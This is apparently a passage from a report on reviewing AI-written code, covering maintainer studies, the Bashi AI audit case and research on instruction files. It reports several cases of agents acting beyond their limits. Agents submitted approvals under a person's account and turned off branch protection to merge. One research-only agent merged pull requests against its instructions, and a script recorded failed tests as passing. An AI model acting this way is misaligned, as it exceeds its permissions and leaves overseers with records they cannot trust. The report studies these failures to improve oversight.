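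The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although all of them had previously been merged. METR used that figure as the baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. The estimate that about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests would fail review already includes this correction. On average, a model's adjusted score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

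Reviewers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs. Others solved it but broke something elsewhere in the project. Others worked but had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The mix of reasons varied by model, and METR found GPT-5 considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

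This weakens Monperrus's argument from SWE-bench scores, since METR's maintainers would have sent back much of the work that earned them.

The experiment is weaker evidence against current agents than it first appears. Its five models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. METR found that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and later models probably produce fewer of these faults. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR says it did not find a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems.

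The maintainers' reviews were also slightly artificial, because they couldn't run the project's usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. They rejected almost a third of the human-written changes, a reminder that human review is inconsistent. METR also asked them how far each change had come towards being ready to merge, and the human-written ones averaged about 90%. So in many cases the maintainers rejected work they considered nearly finished, and another maintainer might have accepted it.

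METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of those problems. The sample is small, but in these projects a merge gate could reasonably block changes that failed the tests, although passing them was a much weaker reason to merge.

### Faults that people catch and tests miss

A test detects a fault only if someone wrote a check for the behaviour that went wrong. The shop's date filter could pass every test and still show the wrong orders to a customer in another time zone, because all the tests use the shop's time zone. The agent might also have broken the invoices page, which has no tests, by changing a shared function. These two faults correspond to METR's first two reasons for rejection. The duplicate time function that the shop's reviewer spotted belongs to the third, since it works today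 and causes trouble only when someone corrects one copy and forgets the other.

Of the 158 survey respondents who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes are harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its business, such as undocumented constraints and the reasons for earlier decisions. Tests can't catch violations of a rule that nobody wrote down. The agent that hid cancelled orders before the refund arrived broke a rule of this kind.

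METR's maintainers could find such faults more easily because of how they worked. They knew the projects well, and the changes were probably short, since human-written solutions to the same kind of problem averaged about 17 lines. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they had no reason to hurry. They also had to give a reason for every rejection, which is harder to do after only a quick look.

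Reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study had twice as many changes to review as before, and the median change was more than three times as long as METR's average solution. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that people accept more wrong code as the code becomes harder to follow. So a team can't assume that its own approvers would catch what METR's maintainers caught. It could get closer to the maintainers' conditions by keeping changes small, sending them to someone who knows that part of the system, and asking for human approval less often so that each review can take longer, which is the main argument for risk tiers.

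METR compared maintainers with tests, not with review agents. An agent that reads the whole repository might well notice a duplicate function or a broken invoices page. The experiment therefore shows that a change needs further review after it passes the tests, but not that a person must do it. People have a clearer advantage with unwritten requirements, but only if they know them. A reviewer from another team would have had no more reason than the agent to ask about the cancelled orders.

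## Whether an approval record shows that a person decided

An approval without comments doesn't show how closely the reviewer read the change. When coding agents work through their developers' accounts, it also doesn't show whether a person was involved. A GitHub approval records an account, a version of the code, a verdict and a time, and it looks the same whether the account's owner or an agent submitted it.

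Companies nevertheless show these records to auditors as proof of separation of duties. Manji, the technical lead at the London startup Bashi AI, noticed the problem while the company was preparing for such an audit. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines all 786 pull requests that the company merged in its first twelve weeks of development, from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Most of the agents worked through Manji's account.

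### What auditors and security standards require

In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under criterion CC8.1 in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". Under the accompanying notes, the company authorises a change before developing it, then tests and approves it before putting it into effect, and has a process for emergency changes.

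The criterion doesn't require the approver to be a person, or two people to take part. AICPA addressed the second point when it revised the notes in 2022. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the revision makes sure that nobody can approve or test their own work. Guidance from the audit firm Sensiba, *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, calls for at least two people in every code change. A company can achieve this by having peers review each change, requiring approval of whole releases, or denying developers access to production.

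Companies therefore have some choice. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes how one firm worked with its auditors, Richey May, to replace its rule that an engineer must approve every pull request.

SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, is much stricter at its highest level. Under its *Source* requirements, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, a line of development whose rules the platform enforces. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Both must agree to the final version, so edits made during the review must be reviewed too. An organisation may exempt a trusted robot, such as a bot that updates dependencies, but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that follows whatever one developer types would probably not qualify.

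Taken literally, this rule requires more reviewers when an agent writes the change. A developer who uploads her own code needs one reviewer, because she is the other trusted person. If an agent uploads the code, two people must review it, unless the developer who directed the agent counts as the uploader.

### How agents came to approve changes at Bashi AI

Bashi AI's software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for analysts at credit funds. The company needed the audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents. Its engineering team is Manji and two software engineers, and all three use agents. Manji attributes 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker. He inferred that the other 428 were agents' work because they came from his account, where agents opened nearly everything.

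Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel. Some wrote code, one tracked the work and carried out the merges, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All of these agents shared a single account with Manji, and that account could also change the settings that protected the main branch.

From 3 October, the merge gate let a change into the main branch only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required set of tests had passed. When an engineer opened a pull request, one of Manji's agents reviewed it and approved it through his account. The agent usually gave its approval with a script that first confirmed every check had passed. GitHub compares accounts, so it treated this as a second person's approval.

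### A test for each merge

Manji checked the gate by recomputing its result from GitHub's records, without assuming that the platform had enforced its own rules. A merge passes his test if it meets two conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that the team merged. This must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody may have dismissed it.
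2. The last run of the required tests to start on that version before the merge had also finished before the merge, and had succeeded.

An approval of an earlier version is not evidence that anyone approved lines added later, and tests that pass an hour after a merge can't have justified the merge.

Agents built a redesign of the product's pages as a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one, #1337, would merge into the main branch, and each of the others built on the one below it. On 14 October, an engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. An agent then merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds, so that the whole redesign could enter the main branch through #1337.

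| | #1337 | #1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Main branch | Branch of the pull request below |
| Approval of the final version | 17:51:59 | None, only of an earlier version |
| Tests started on the final version | 18:06:05 | 17:27:29 |
| Merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Result | Passes | Fails both conditions |

The agent merged #1345 into #1344, then merged #1344 nine seconds later. The first merge had created a new version of #1344 that nobody had approved or tested. The tests later passed on that version, but they started more than ten minutes after the agent had merged it.

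The final version of #1337 was also new, because it now contained the other seven changes. But it was going into a protected branch, so GitHub cancelled the engineer's first approval. The engineer then approved the new version, and the tests passed 14 seconds before the merge.

The failure of #1344 did not break the company's rule, which covered only the main and production branches. Reviewing the combined change at the end is reasonable, and SLSA also requires a new review when reviewed code moves between branches. But the combined change had 1,325 lines in 56 files, and the record can't show whether the engineer read it as closely as the eight separate approvals had implied.

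### Seventy-one approvals by an agent

All 263 merges into the main branch between 3 and 16 October passed the test, excluding those from a bot that updates dependencies. In 192 of them, the valid approval came from one of the two engineers' accounts. In the other 71 (27%), it came only from Manji's account, and an agent submitted it each time.

Manji found this by matching GitHub's events to saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. He checked 15 randomly chosen matches by hand, and all were correct. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried a marker showing that an engineer's agent had worked on it. In those cases, one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one person approving another's work.

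A person may have made the decision on all 71 changes, on none or on any number in between. Sometimes Manji decided and an agent passed his decision on, and sometimes he left the decision to an agent he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which was which, and the transcripts show only that an agent issued the command.

The other 192 aren't proven human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer told him that review agents draft the reviews. GitHub lets administrators count an approval from Copilot toward a merge, but that approval is at least recognisable as an agent's.

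By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. He also expects the auditor to assume that he gave the approvals himself, so he plans to disclose in the company's system description that agents submitted them. No auditor has assessed the evidence yet. CC8.1 does not specify a human approver, so an auditor might accept approvals that the company openly attributes to agents. A record that attributes an agent's judgment to the technical lead would be harder to accept.

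The case comes from one small company, where the author directed the agents, held administrator rights and chose which incidents to record. Claude helped him analyse the data and write the paper. The evidence for the 71 approvals comes from platform records and transcripts, so it doesn't depend much on his memory, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

### Who starts and who merges in public projects

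In a much larger study, *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) found that people still control nearly all merges. They traced 29,585 pull requests, most from April to September 2025, involving five coding tools in public GitHub projects. For each, they recorded which account made the first commit and which carried out the merge.

Agents' accounts started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people's accounts started more than 95% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People's accounts carried out nearly all the merges in both groups. Automated accounts carried out only 54, or 0.24% of the total.

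In 33 of those 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change first and the bot only completed the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review. Someone may have configured the project in advance to merge any change that passed its tests, so Chung and Hassan treat 21 as the maximum number of merges that agents could have decided on their own.

The Bashi AI case suggests that this maximum is too low. Chung and Hassan classified an account as an agent's if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", so they would have classified Manji's account as a person's. Yet from 28 September to 16 October, agents carried out or scheduled at least 310 of the 317 merges recorded under his name, excluding the dependency bot's pull requests. The larger study therefore shows that people's accounts execute the merges, but not that people are using those accounts. The same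 problem may inflate the share of pull requests that people appear to have started with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code.

### How changes merged without evidence

Before 3 October, many of Bashi AI's merges did not meet the standard. In the setup period, which ended on 27 September, only 103 of 391 met it. The main reason was that administrators could merge without an approval, and usually did. Tests were rarely the reason, since they had succeeded before 379 of the merges.

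The team began working under the approval rule on 28 September, and 18 of the 59 merges over the next five days failed it. Seventeen of these went into protected branches under deliberate exceptions, most of them during a recorded security emergency. Agents' scripts turned off enforcement just before a merge and restored it afterwards. Thirteen of the 17 received approval later, and four never did. SOC 2 allows for emergency changes, so Manji expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded procedure differently from no approval.

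SLSA is stricter about such gaps. Each time an organisation suspends a control and changes the branch, it can no longer claim to have enforced that control continuously and has to start again from a new version.

Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. The account they used to approve changes also let them suspend the approval requirement. The account would have this weakness even if only Manji used it, but agents could exploit it routinely and within seconds.

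On 1 October, a merge script recorded that four changes had passed the required tests when none had. It had read each pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required tests on the latest version. Enforcement was off at the time, so nothing blocked the merges. The company's change log repeated the error, which is a reason to check such logs against the platform's records. The script now looks up the result of the required tests.

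After 3 October, the only failures were #1344 and five other merges within stacks, outside the branches that the rule covered.

Instructions to agents needed enforcement because agents did not always follow them. In August, an agent told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team found out only through a routine query. Manji turned corrections of this kind into 45 standing rules, but most existed only as text.

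### What the two engineers read

On 18 October, Manji privately asked each engineer how they review agents' pull requests. On a scale of one to five, one engineer gave a three to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and the other gave a four. The engineer who gave a three explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

That engineer's review agents read the change, run the tests and draft a review. The engineer then checks their findings against real data or files, edits the draft and decides whether to approve. The engineer's approval therefore means that a person has checked those findings and accepted the change, but it is weaker evidence about anything the agents missed.

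Both engineers found reviews most useful when they checked the change against something outside it. One engineer ran a new test five times. It failed three times, although it had passed in CI, and the author fixed it before the merge. The other engineer tries boundary values, and gained little from just reading the diff "like a model would".

Requiring reviewers to approve the exact final version creates some of the least useful work. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code changed after approval. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The first engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". The requirement stops unreviewed edits from getting through, but it also encourages approval by habit.

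Even when a person did decide, the approval record can omit a condition they set. On 16 October, the first engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the software would otherwise treat as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals. Both changes then merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later proposed it separately for one of them. Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes, because the gate doesn't count that as approval.

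Two people gave these answers to their own manager. He told them he might quote them anonymously, but anonymity means little in a team of three, and he accepts that they may have softened their criticism. Their admissions about not reading every line are more credible because neither had much to gain by telling him.

### Recording who decided

Most of Manji's remedies are proposals. The table shows their status at Bashi AI.

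| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents their own accounts | An agent's action looks like a person's | Untested |
| Count only approvals from listed people | An agent can satisfy the approval rule | Untested |
| Let only people change protection settings | An agent can suspend the rule | Untested |
| Record who made each decision | Nobody can tell a relayed decision from a delegated one | Untested |
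| Extend the gate to working branches if their merges need evidence | Approvals can be out of date | Untested |
| Make merge scripts read the required test result | A script can mistake a failure for a pass | In use |
| Recompute the merge test regularly | Enforcement can fail unnoticed | Done once, for the study |

On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so separate accounts aren't enough. Manji therefore suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring approval from one of them. Agents could still comment, and could merge a change once a person had approved it.

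The record of who decided also has to come from somewhere agents can't write to. If an agent adds "approved on the lead's instructions" to a review, the note is no better evidence that a person decided than the approval itself. The simplest solution is for the person to approve the change from an account that no agent can use.

Separate accounts for agents can also let people approve work they requested. Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent for a change to customers' permissions, and the agent opens the pull request under its own name. A rule that only excludes the author would let her approve it, because the agent is the author on record. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that GitHub prevents this for its own agent by not counting the requester's approval, but a company using other agents would need a similar rule. Bashi AI's shared account had avoided this problem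 by accident, because Manji's agents opened their pull requests under his name and so his approval could not count for them.

Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using his account. He plans to separate the accounts, let only people approve changes and edit settings, and decide which branches to protect before the auditor tests the controls. If he had approved the 71 changes himself, he would have had about five a day to review. That is manageable for a team of three and slightly below the median of 6.5 approvals from an engineer's account on days when it approved anything.

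## Writing reviewers' corrections into instruction files

A reviewer who reads only five changes a day still wastes time if she has to make the same comment on all five. The simplest remedy is for an engineer to restate each correction as a rule in the project's instruction file, which the model reads in every later session. This requires no retraining, and anyone on the team can read or edit the rules.

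### A review loop at Microsoft

Two Microsoft engineers, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a routine for doing this, which they observed for four weeks on a platform of more than 35 services. It has five steps:

1. The agent writes or edits code.
2. Before presenting the code, the agent goes through a self-review checklist.
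3. A person reviews the code and comments on it.
4. When the team accepts a comment that points to a general kind of mistake, an engineer adds a rule to the instruction file.
5. Every later session loads the updated file.

The fourth step takes judgment. The engineer who received the comment asks, "Would this mistake plausibly recur in a different context?" In the online shop, a misspelled button label would fail this test. The duplicate time function would pass, because agents will have to convert times again. So would hiding a cancelled order before the customer had received a refund. A rule against hiding such orders might be the most valuable, since nobody had written it down.

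Each rule in the Microsoft file has the same implicit fields, although the engineers store it as ordinary text. This is rule 17:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | New clients for sending web requests to internal services |
| Constraint | Add the client to the security policy that permits such requests |
| Reason | Without the entry, the policy check fails when the program runs |
| Source | A reviewer's comment about a missing entry |
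| Checklist | Item 9 |
| Added | 28 February 2026 |

The policy guards against server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider tricks a server into contacting internal systems. The scope limits the rule to the situation the reviewer had in mind. The reason helps with cases the wording doesn't cover, and the source lets a colleague check later whether the rule still makes sense.

Another published rule shows how a correction can become too general. The agent had joined three negated conditions with "or" where it needed "and". Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe the faulty expression as always true, but that holds only if the three conditions can never all be met at once. For example, no order is both unpaid and refunded, so "not unpaid or not refunded" is true of every order. But "no name or no address" is a sensible test for an incomplete form. The new rule requires "and" when none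 of the conditions is allowed to hold. An agent that applied it to every list of negated conditions would accept forms that had a name but no address.

The team's automatic validation at the start of each session checks that the file has the required sections and that related files are in order, but it can't determine whether a rule is correct. Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge that a wrong rule would multiply errors, because it is treated as authoritative in every session.

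### When two rules conflict

The engineers found one real conflict between the rules. In the programming framework they used, some objects hold a resource, such as a network connection, that the program has to release by disposing of the object. Rule 1 required agents to do this automatically for every such object. Rule 8 prohibited them from disposing of web clients that came from a factory, a component that creates the clients and manages how long they last, so an agent using one of these clients had to break one of the two rules.

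Someone noticed the contradiction during a code review, and the team narrowed rule 1 to allow the exception. This was easy because the team could settle the dispute by checking how the framework behaves. Two teams that prefer different designs couldn't settle their dispute that way, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty consider sharing rules across teams an unsolved problem. They would also like to detect conflicts automatically. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a tool that does part of this. It compares each new correction with the existing rules before storing it, leaves out instructions meant for a single task, and prepares a check to go with the rule where it can.

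### Nine kinds of error and no recurrence

Over the four weeks, the Microsoft file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, plus at least 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist. By Aggarwal and Ghalaty's own count, 11 of the 18 rules came from reviews (seven from people and four from bots), three followed errors in production, and four came from "proactive analysis", although they present the rules, standards and checklist all as the product of review feedback.

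Their main result concerns nine kinds of error, including the missing policy entry and the disposal of factory clients. After the engineers wrote a rule against each one, none recurred in 74 "session-exposures". This number is the sum, across the nine rules, of the sessions recorded after each rule was added. The policy rule, for example, contributes seven. Only 11 sessions were recorded in total, so most of them count several times.

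A session-exposure can be counted even when the agent had no chance to make the mistake. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for generating code. Three were for reviewing pull requests and two for investigating incidents, and an agent reading logs has little chance to forget a policy entry for a new client. Even if all nine rules had been in place and relevant during all four code-generation sessions, those sessions would account for only 36 of the 74 exposures.

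Nobody knows how often the errors would have occurred without the rules, either. If each kind of error would have turned up in one session out of a hundred, the chance of seeing none in 74 exposures would be about 48%, even if the rules did nothing. If the rate were one in ten, the same result would be very unlikely with ineffective rules. The team wrote each rule just after a mistake, so the list probably includes some rare mistakes that wouldn't have recurred soon anyway. The count also leaves out any recurrence that reviewers didn't notice.

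The engineers also report that reviewers spent less time on mechanical issues. Five of the 36 comments they sorted concerned mechanical correctness or style, but they give no comparable count from before the rules existed, so the size of any shift is unknown. They acknowledge that they had no control group and propose testing agents with and without the rules on the same queue of tasks.

### Forty-five corrections at Bashi AI

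Manji asked what would happen if an agent ignored the corrections at his company, Bashi AI. Between 21 September and 8 October, the company accumulated 45 standing corrections in memory files for later sessions. Three had a mechanism that enforced them, and seven had one that partly enforced them. The other 35 were only text, which an agent would see only if its session was given the file. A model helped classify the corrections and no second person repeated the work, so the boundary between "partly enforced" and "not enforced" is approximate.

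The team corrected the script that had recorded failed tests as passing. A standing written rule now also forbids agents to record a merge as passing without first looking up the required test, but because the script is fixed, the merge no longer depends on an agent remembering that rule.

Manji did not measure how often agents followed the 35 unenforced corrections. His best evidence against relying on them is a single case, in which the research agent merged two pull requests against its instructions. The case is worrying because a brief for the task at hand should be easier to follow than a general rule in a long file.

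### How often agents comply

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files from 268 public repositories with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made while those files were in force. They used a language model to extract the instructions and kept those that were explicit and described a concrete action that leaves a trace in the project's files. They excluded "Run the linter", for example, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. A second model wrote scripts to check whether the commits followed the remaining instructions. Of these, 2,053 had a working script and at least one commit to test it on.

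The average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either in every relevant commit (54.4% of instructions) or in none (37.3%). They followed the remaining 8.3% in some commits.

Small samples explain part of this split. Half the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had exactly one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were still at one extreme or the other.

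Errors in the scripts are a bigger problem. Voria and colleagues checked 94 of them by hand and found that only 67 tested what the instruction required. The most common error was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as if it were the rule. Such a script could fail every commit, so the study would list an instruction that agents always follow as one they never follow. Other scripts were too lenient and reported compliance when there was nothing to check. The researchers filtered out most such cases but can't say which kind of error had the larger effect.

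They also couldn't observe what agents would have done without the files. An agent may use a project's naming style because the surrounding code does, not because of the instruction. The Microsoft study has the same weakness, since an agent might have avoided the nine errors for reasons unrelated to the rules.

Even so, the split means a team that tests only a few rules learns little about whether agents follow the rest. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than instructions about testing (63.6% compared with 49.2%). Copilot also followed instructions more often than Claude Code (66.0% compared with 52.2%), though the two agents' files may have contained different kinds of instructions. A team that changes agents should therefore test its rules again.

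### A rule that no agent follows by chance

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used an arbitrary rule to separate the effect of an instruction file from what agents would have done anyway. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, he gave agents coding tasks in two web projects. The instruction file told them to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, agents included the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in about 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons.

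The file therefore caused the behaviour, though not dependably. McMillan then varied the file to see what made a difference:

- He lengthened it from 25 lines to 500.
- He moved the rule from the top to the bottom, in five positions.
- He added further instruction files.
- He added a second file that told agents to keep such comments out of functions.

None of these changes had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, his analysis favoured no effect in the range he tested. For position and the number of files, he could rule out only differences of more than about six percentage points.

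These results neither support nor refute Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines. McMillan measured compliance with one easy rule, and a longer file may still make it harder for an agent to follow fifty rules at once. The results also don't show that contradictions are harmless. Agents that kept adding the comment at the same rate broke the second file's instruction each time they added it, just as Microsoft's agents would have had to break either rule 1 or rule 8.

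Whether agents followed the rule depended much more on the task than on the layout of the file. They followed it in 84% of functions when they built a button and in 45% when they reworked an existing sidebar. The two tasks differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this gap.

Compliance also tended to fall within a session. The odds that an agent would include the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that complied 70% of the time would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs an independent test. Compliance fell steeply when agents built an analytics page but showed no overall decline when they added a login system. In sessions where an agent omitted the comment, it typically first did so by the fourth function, then included it in about half of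 the later ones.

He suggests using hooks to repeat the rule during the session, and linters or CI to check the result afterwards. Microsoft's checklist may have a similar benefit, since agents go through it after writing the code and just before presenting it. Aggarwal and Ghalaty did not test the checklist separately from the rest of the loop.

McMillan kept the wording of his rule fixed. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports tests of nearly the same rule in Python, worded in four styles, on 86 tasks. Depending on the style, Claude Opus 5 followed the rule in 64–78% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17–72%. If agents ignore a rule, an engineer should therefore try rewriting it before moving it up the file. Voria and colleagues recommend stating one concrete action per rule, in the imperative, without qualifiers such as "when appropriate".

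### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Agents have much more trouble with rules that require them not to do the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes a test of four agents on the policies of open-source projects. The agents sometimes followed policies that required an extra step, such as disclosing the use of AI or verifying the work. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for example, disclosed AI use in 37% of cases and verified its work in 42%. None of the four agents ever followed, without help, a policy that required them to refuse the task or hand it over to a person.

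One reason is that agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Unlike AGENTS.md, such a file doesn't load automatically. When the researchers quoted the disclosure rule to the agents, Sonnet 4.6's compliance rose to 77%. But quoting the prohibition word for word had almost no effect. Three agents still never refused, and Codex with GPT-5.5 refused in at most 10% of cases. No agent handed over the task under any condition.

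The developer's request probably competes with the rule. An agent can disclose that AI wrote a change and still complete it, but to obey a ban it has to refuse the request. The agent at Bashi AI that was meant only to do research failed in much the same way. A written ban like NetBSD's is therefore unlikely to stop an agent whose user has asked for a patch.

### Why following a rule need not solve more tasks

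*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete their work. The researchers gave four combinations of agent and model 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent did the tasks with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file. The researchers also tested model-written files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench. An agent succeeded at a task if its code passed the tests.

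The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the model-written files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files raised costs by 20% or more, and the developers' files raised costs by up to 19%.

The files did change how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and less than once in a hundred tasks when the file didn't. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read and searched more of the project, which explains much of the added cost. The project overviews that many files include didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

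An agent can follow instructions and still solve no more tasks. The simplest reason is that many rules concern things the tests don't measure. An agent that uses the shop's shared time function passes the same tests as one that writes its own. METR's maintainers rejected some working code for this kind of reason, so a rule could save reviewers from writing a comment without improving a benchmark score.

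Other instructions repeat what an agent would find out for itself, such as where the tests are. Reading these instructions takes time and money but doesn't help the agent. Running more tests helps only if they reveal a fault the agent can fix.

An average success rate can also hide the effect of a useful rule. If a warning prevents a failure in one task out of fifty, it raises the success rate by two percentage points, which is about the size of the gain that Gloaguen and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that good and bad effects may cancel out across tasks in their results, and that narrow rules against known failures may still be worth having. Rules from reviewers' corrections are usually this narrow, while the files in the experiment covered much more.

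Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a study by Lulla and colleagues, cited by Voria and colleagues, agents took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens in projects with an AGENTS.md file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) mentions one evaluation in which the files improved task success and another in which they made no measurable difference to correctness. The effect probably depends on whether a file tells the agent something it needs and can't easily discover.

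### What a written rule saves the reviewer

The experiments with a comparison group show that a line in a file can change what agents do, so Microsoft's rules probably had some effect, though they are unlikely to work every time. Agents seem to follow instructions most dependably when the instructions name a specific tool or command for the job at hand. They are less reliable when they have to apply a rule repeatedly in a long session, and they almost never follow a rule that tells them to abandon the task.

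A team can test its own rules without a large study. The shop could give the agent ten past requests that involved time conversion, running each several times with the rule about the shared function and several times without it. If the agent writes a duplicate function as often with the rule as without it, an engineer should reword or delete the rule.

Suppose that without the rule, the agent duplicates the function in 20 of 100 such changes, and that the rule prevents two-thirds of these cases. The reviewer would then make the comment about seven times instead of 20, but she would still have to look for duplicates in all 100 changes because she doesn't know which seven have one. A review agent that reads the same rule might find some of them, but she could stop looking only if a check reliably found all seven.

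## Extracting rules from past review comments

An engineer turned the reviewer's comment about the duplicate time function into a rule soon after the review, but most corrections never become rules. A team that has reviewed code for years has thousands of comments on old pull requests, and some of them record conventions that aren't written down anywhere else. Several companies now use a language model to read these comments, pick out the ones worth keeping and restate them as rules, which a review agent then applies to new changes.

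Zaides describes a small example in *Building a code reviewer from your team's PR history*. An engineer at his company had Claude read three years of his team's review comments and write a profile of each reviewer, citing the pull requests behind each pattern. According to one profile, a colleague would veto any dependency on the MobX library. The engineers recognised one another in the output, so the profiles probably captured real habits. But a reviewer's habits include personal preferences that the team never agreed on, and a tool that copies those habits turns the preferences into standards.

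### Google started from written guidance

An earlier system, Google's AutoCommenter, avoided the problem by using only rules that already existed. Google has formal style guides for 15 programming languages, and its reviewers often end a comment with a link to the passage the code violates, so nobody had to work out which rule the reviewer had in mind. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained a model on about 800,000 examples built from such comments. Given a file, the model outputs a position in the code and a link to the relevant guidance.

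Google's AutoCommenter learned some outdated advice from old review comments. Soon after about 3,000 volunteers began using it in July 2022, many complained about its advice on Python imports. Google had changed that guideline earlier in the year, but much of the training data predated the change. Other guidelines were current but produced comments that weren't worth acting on, such as requests to add a missing full stop. After 15 developers had rated about 370 comments, the team blocked 17 guidelines. Without those guidelines, the share of comments that users had marked as useful would have been 66% instead of 54%.

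All of Google's developers had AutoCommenter by October 2023. Vijayvergiya and colleagues estimate that code authors resolve about 40% of its comments. However, in an experiment covering about half of the company's developers, they found no significant change in how long reviews took or how much time developers spent on them.

AutoCommenter also can't enforce a convention that isn't in a document. No style guide would include the online shop's rule about cancelled orders and refunds, so a tool could learn it only from review comments.

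### Why most comments make poor rules

A reviewer writes for one author about a few lines of code, so comments like "Same here" and "can we rename this?" make sense only next to those lines. Centellas-Claros (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, inspected a widely used collection of review comments and found many that could not reliably teach a model to give useful feedback on the code they were attached to. Filtering out these comments was not easy, even with a language model that had been given a list of the typical problems.

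An experiment at ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, suggests how much the choice of training data matters. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a review model on the same amount of data. The first learned from a random sample of past human review comments, and only 16.8% of its findings were correct. The second learned from data chosen and organised under a list of 219 rules, and 57.0% of its findings were correct. The test cases came from the same list, which favours the second version, and a language model judged whether the findings were correct. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that random sampling is a bad idea.

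Each extra rule also adds expense or work. In Zaides's example, running a separate agent for each reviewer's profile cost about $20 for one 469-line change. The engineer cut this to about $3 by using cheaper models and removing the parts of each profile that didn't apply to the change. Aggarwal and Ghalaty could add a rule for every general mistake because their file was still short. A team that did the same with several years of comments would have far more text for its agents to search and its engineers to maintain.

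### Which comments become rules

Commercial tools mostly rely on how people responded to a comment. Qodo's *Rule Miner* describes a feature of the company's AI review product that reads up to about 1,000 recently merged pull requests in each repository. The feature considers only comments that name a specific problem and led the author to change the code. The coding-tool company Cursor added learned rules to its review agent, Bugbot, in April 2026. Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot learns from developers' reactions and replies to its comments, and from human comments about faults it missed.

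| System | Evidence for a new rule | Evidence against it later |
|---|---|---|
| Qodo | Authors applied the fix, and the comment recurs or comes from a reviewer with strong ownership of the code | Developers dismiss the suggestions it produces |
| Bugbot | Reactions, replies and human comments on missed faults | Consistently negative feedback |
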